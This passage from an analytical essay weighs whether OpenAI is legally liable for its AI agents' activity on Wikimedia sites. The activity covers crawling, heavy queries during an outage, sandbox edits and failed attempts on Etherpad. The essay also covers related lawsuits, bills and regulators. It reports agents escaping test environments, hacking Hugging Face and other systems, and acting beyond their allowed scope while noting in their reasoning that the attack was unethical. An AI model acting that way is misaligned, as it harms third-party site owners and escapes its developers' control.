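Her argument is strongest if the party that can prevent harm most cheaply should be responsible for it, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). OpenAI decides when its agents run, which websites they can reach and which behaviour to reward. If OpenAI doesn't restrict them, every site they might visit needs its own filters and people to watch the logs. If 10,000 websites each spent 20 hours a year on this, the total would be 200,000 hours, about what 100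 full-time employees work in a year. OpenAI could probably restrict its own agents with much less work.

The same reasoning is less favourable to Wikimedia on the outage. Wikimedia knew that the query service ran on an abandoned database that a moderate number of slow queries could overwhelm, and only Wikimedia could replace that database. OpenAI could not easily have known about the weakness.

Muncaster presents Jamie Beckland of APIContext as agreeing with Deckelmann. But Beckland also said that every organisation with a public service must now be equipped to recognise agents and block them when necessary, which would leave much of the work to site owners.

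### What Altman said about "bad things"

Greig ended his story on Wikimedia's statement with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Altman made the remark in an interview that Politico published on 4 October, the day before the statement, so he was not replying to Wikimedia, though readers of Greig's story could easily think he was. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Politico's reporter had asked how Altman's view of AI rules differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic.

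Altman argued that preventing every harmful use of AI would require severely restricting who may use it. He would reject such restrictions even if they guaranteed no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He was willing to accept "bounded risks" that developers understand, but not catastrophic risks such as "a serious loss of control to AI" (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*).

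Wikipedia makes a similar trade. It lets anyone edit and puts up with some vandalism because openness has brought it far more good edits than bad ones. But Wikipedia's community chose that policy and also does the cleaning up. When an AI agent misuses Etherpad, Wikimedia has to clean up after training or testing that benefits OpenAI.

Altman's argument also concerns people's access to AI. If the agents on Wikimedia's sites were in training or testing, as in OpenAI's other known incidents, restricting them would not have taken anything away from OpenAI's customers. Even if AI does far more good than harm, that doesn't determine who should pay for the harm. A company whose technology is so beneficial should find it easier to compensate the people it hurts.

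Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected to letting "a handful of tech oligarchs" make the decision for everyone else. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, paraphrased Altman as telling the public to "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Marcus's paraphrase leaves out the limits Altman set. DeSantis's objection is harder to answer, because Wikimedia had no say in the risks OpenAI took with its servers. Altman does accept some regulation. In August OpenAI backed a California law that requires AI companies to report any loss of control of a model.

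### The argument that the harm was small

Some people might reply that Wikimedia has little to complain about. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument in full, but OpenAI came close over the German wiki when, according to The Next Web, it disputed that its agents' behaviour amounted to hacking.

The case against making OpenAI pay would be roughly that Wikimedia publishes its content under licences that let anyone reuse it, even commercially, and built its APIs for programs. The pages the agents crawled may have amounted to about an hour of ordinary bot traffic. Sandboxes exist for test edits, and the attempts on Etherpad failed. If OpenAI had to pay, a student whose script sends slow queries might have to pay too, and fear of liability would discourage the reuse that Wikimedia exists to promote.

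This argument is fairly convincing for the crawling and most of the queries, but much less so for the rest. A free licence lets people copy an article but doesn't oblige Wikimedia to serve copies as fast as they request them. Wikimedia invites people to edit, but it requires bot operators to seek approval first, and no invitation covered attempts to compromise Etherpad. The small harm is a good reason for OpenAI to owe only a little, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI entirely.

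### How the law would treat the agents' actions

Wikimedia and OpenAI are both based in California, so the most relevant laws are the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Both are criminal laws that also let some victims sue.

Heavy use of a public API is probably not unauthorised access under the federal act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court said that liability under the act depends on whether the "gates" to a computer, or to part of it, are up or down for a particular user. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), which involved a company that scraped public profiles, the federal appeals court for the western states concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open. The Wikidata Query Service is similarly open, because it requires no password.

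A direct warning might change this. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken both the federal and the Californian law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. But Facebook's data was behind a login, so a warning might matter less on a public service. Wikimedia is not known to have sent OpenAI such a letter before or during the outage, and its engineers did not know whose scraper they were blocking.

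California's act also forbids knowingly disrupting a computer service without permission. This fits the outage better than a rule about access alone, because it also concerns the effect of the traffic. Wikimedia would still have to prove that the agents' queries helped cause the disruption, and a statement that they "may have contributed" is far from proof.

Breaking a site's rules is usually not enough for a hacking claim either. The court in *Power Ventures* wrote that a violation of terms of use, without more, does not violate the federal act, so the missing bot approval would not by itself turn a sandbox edit into a computer crime. A claim for breach of contract is possible, and hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on that ground. An agent that only opens a public page may not have agreed to any contract, but Wikimedia's editing form states that anyone who publishes a change accepts its terms.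 California's 1999 electronic transactions law lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Wikimedia might win such a claim and still recover almost nothing, because a test edit in a sandbox does hardly any damage.

The failed attempts on Etherpad may be Wikimedia's strongest claim. The federal act expressly makes attempts a crime, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a break-in succeeded. A private plaintiff generally needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of responding to an attack and assessing the damage. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of staff time would meet that threshold. California's act lets an owner recover the reasonable cost of checking that a system was not altered. However, Wikimedia could count only the hours it spent on Etherpad, not the time it spent tracing harmless edits.

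The hardest legal question is whose intent matters. Both laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told an agent to attack Etherpad. A court could treat an agent like an employee, whose actions and knowledge often count as the employer's. But courts developed those rules for people, and a model's written reasoning may not count as knowledge in the legal sense.

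A court could instead ask what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the agents run. The public broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. No such decision by staff is known in Wikimedia's case, but the dates could matter a great deal. The outage ended on 11 May, before agents were seen on OpenAI's internal message board in late May. If the attempts on Etherpad came in August, though, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had no warning.

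A negligence claim would avoid the problem of intent, because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial, and Wikimedia's loss is mostly staff time.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

A California court may soon have to decide some of these questions. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST's central claim is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

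LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing its agents to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a section of the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

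This should prevent OpenAI from simply blaming its agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted *knowingly*, which the hacking law requires. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was "out of scope and unethical". The most important question for Wikimedia is whether that amounts to knowledge on OpenAI's part, because almost any claim over the attempts on Etherpad would raise it.

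The court may never reach the question of liability. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury of its own, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST argues that it was injured because its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and others about the attack. That argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court accepted that staff time an association had diverted to oppose an insurer's policy could count as such an injury. Wikimedia would find it easier to show an injury, since its staff were investigating activity on its own servers.

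LASST's suit asks for an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers, not for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. The complaint by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, lists Wikimedia among the earlier cases, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but this is not an admission that the agents' activity on Wikimedia's sites was among those incidents.

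Bonta seeks an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, less than OpenAI spends in half a day reviewing its agents' records. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled, but in either case the penalties wouldn't go to the victims.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta also wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost. This may not help Wikimedia much, because courts have mostly used restitution under the Unfair Competition Law to return money that a company took, and OpenAI took none from Wikimedia. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". No court appears to have ruled on the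 merits of either case by early December.

### What lawmakers and regulators have done

US senators discussed liability at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, five days before Wikimedia published its findings. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws might already offer some ways to hold developers responsible.

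Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). These standards would suit Wikimedia badly because product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and an agent still in training is not yet a product that anyone has sold.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have also introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill might cover the attempts on Etherpad, if it includes failed attempts, but probably not the crawling or the queries. It is uncertain whether the bill will pass, because much of Hawley's party and the White House disagree with his position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability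 for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would come closer to covering Wikimedia's case. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Wikimedia would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to harm it, but it would still have to prove that the agents were OpenAI's and what damage they did. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it, Wikimedia probably could not use it for what happened in 2026.

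The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Wikimedia's case doesn't fit this description well, because agents that already had permission to read the web could have done everything Wikimedia found. The EU's AI Act also defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious harm to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a four-day partial outage of a query service is unlikely to qualify. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts training and testing outside the Act entirely. Wikimedia would not receive the money from any fine the Commission imposed on OpenAI.

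Australia's government began planning stricter rules after an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Rules that protect only Australian systems would not cover Wikimedia's servers in Virginia or Texas. The new rules could help Wikimedia indirectly if they required companies that sell AI in Australia to control their agents everywhere.

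### What would help a nonprofit host

| Remedy | What it could give Wikimedia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Money for staff time and servers | Wikimedia must prove who ran the agents and what harm they did |
| Mandatory notice | An early warning, while its logs still exist | OpenAI must first notice the activity |
| Identification duties | A quick way to recognise agents and limit them | Agents that escape their restrictions may not be identifiable |
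| Controls on developers | Fewer unwanted agents | They must apply during training, not just before release |

Compensation is the fairest remedy in principle, but suing for it may cost more than the victim would recover. If Wikimedia's investigation took 500 hours at $100 an hour, its loss would be $50,000, and a contested lawsuit could easily cost more. The owner of a small wiki would have even less reason to sue. A law that set a fixed payment for each incident would help, because owners would not have to prove the value of every hour they lost.

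A duty to give notice would probably have helped Wikimedia more. If OpenAI recognised on 21 June what its agents were doing on the German wiki, a duty to warn the public within 15 days would have required a warning by 6 July. Wikimedia would then have had about a month before it normally deleted the visitors' addresses recorded at the start of the outage. A duty to tell only the German wiki's owner would not have helped Wikimedia. OpenAI now notifies site owners voluntarily, which shows that it can, but it sets the criteria itself.

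Identifying agents would help with the large volume of ordinary requests, which OpenAI might never consider worth a notice. It is also the only one of these remedies Wikimedia specifically asked for. A duty to identify agents would have to cover training and testing as well as products.

The same is true of controls on developers. The MONITOR Act, another bill that Transformer describes, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval could come too late to protect websites that agents visit in training. Florida has asked a judge for a stricter control, an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine agents before release. Bri Frost of the security training company Cloud Range suggested to Muncaster giving an agent a vague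 task to see whether it tries to get around its restrictions, a test these evaluators could use.

Wikimedia has not publicly asked OpenAI for payment and does not appear to have taken legal action. It may be waiting for the results of its joint analysis with OpenAI, and would struggle to prove its case without them. Suing over the traffic would also be risky, because a ruling that heavy automated use of a public website is hacking could threaten researchers and volunteers who run bots. It might even affect Wikipedia's own citation tools, which fetch pages from other websites without permission. A claim limited to the attempts on Etherpad would carry much less of that risk.
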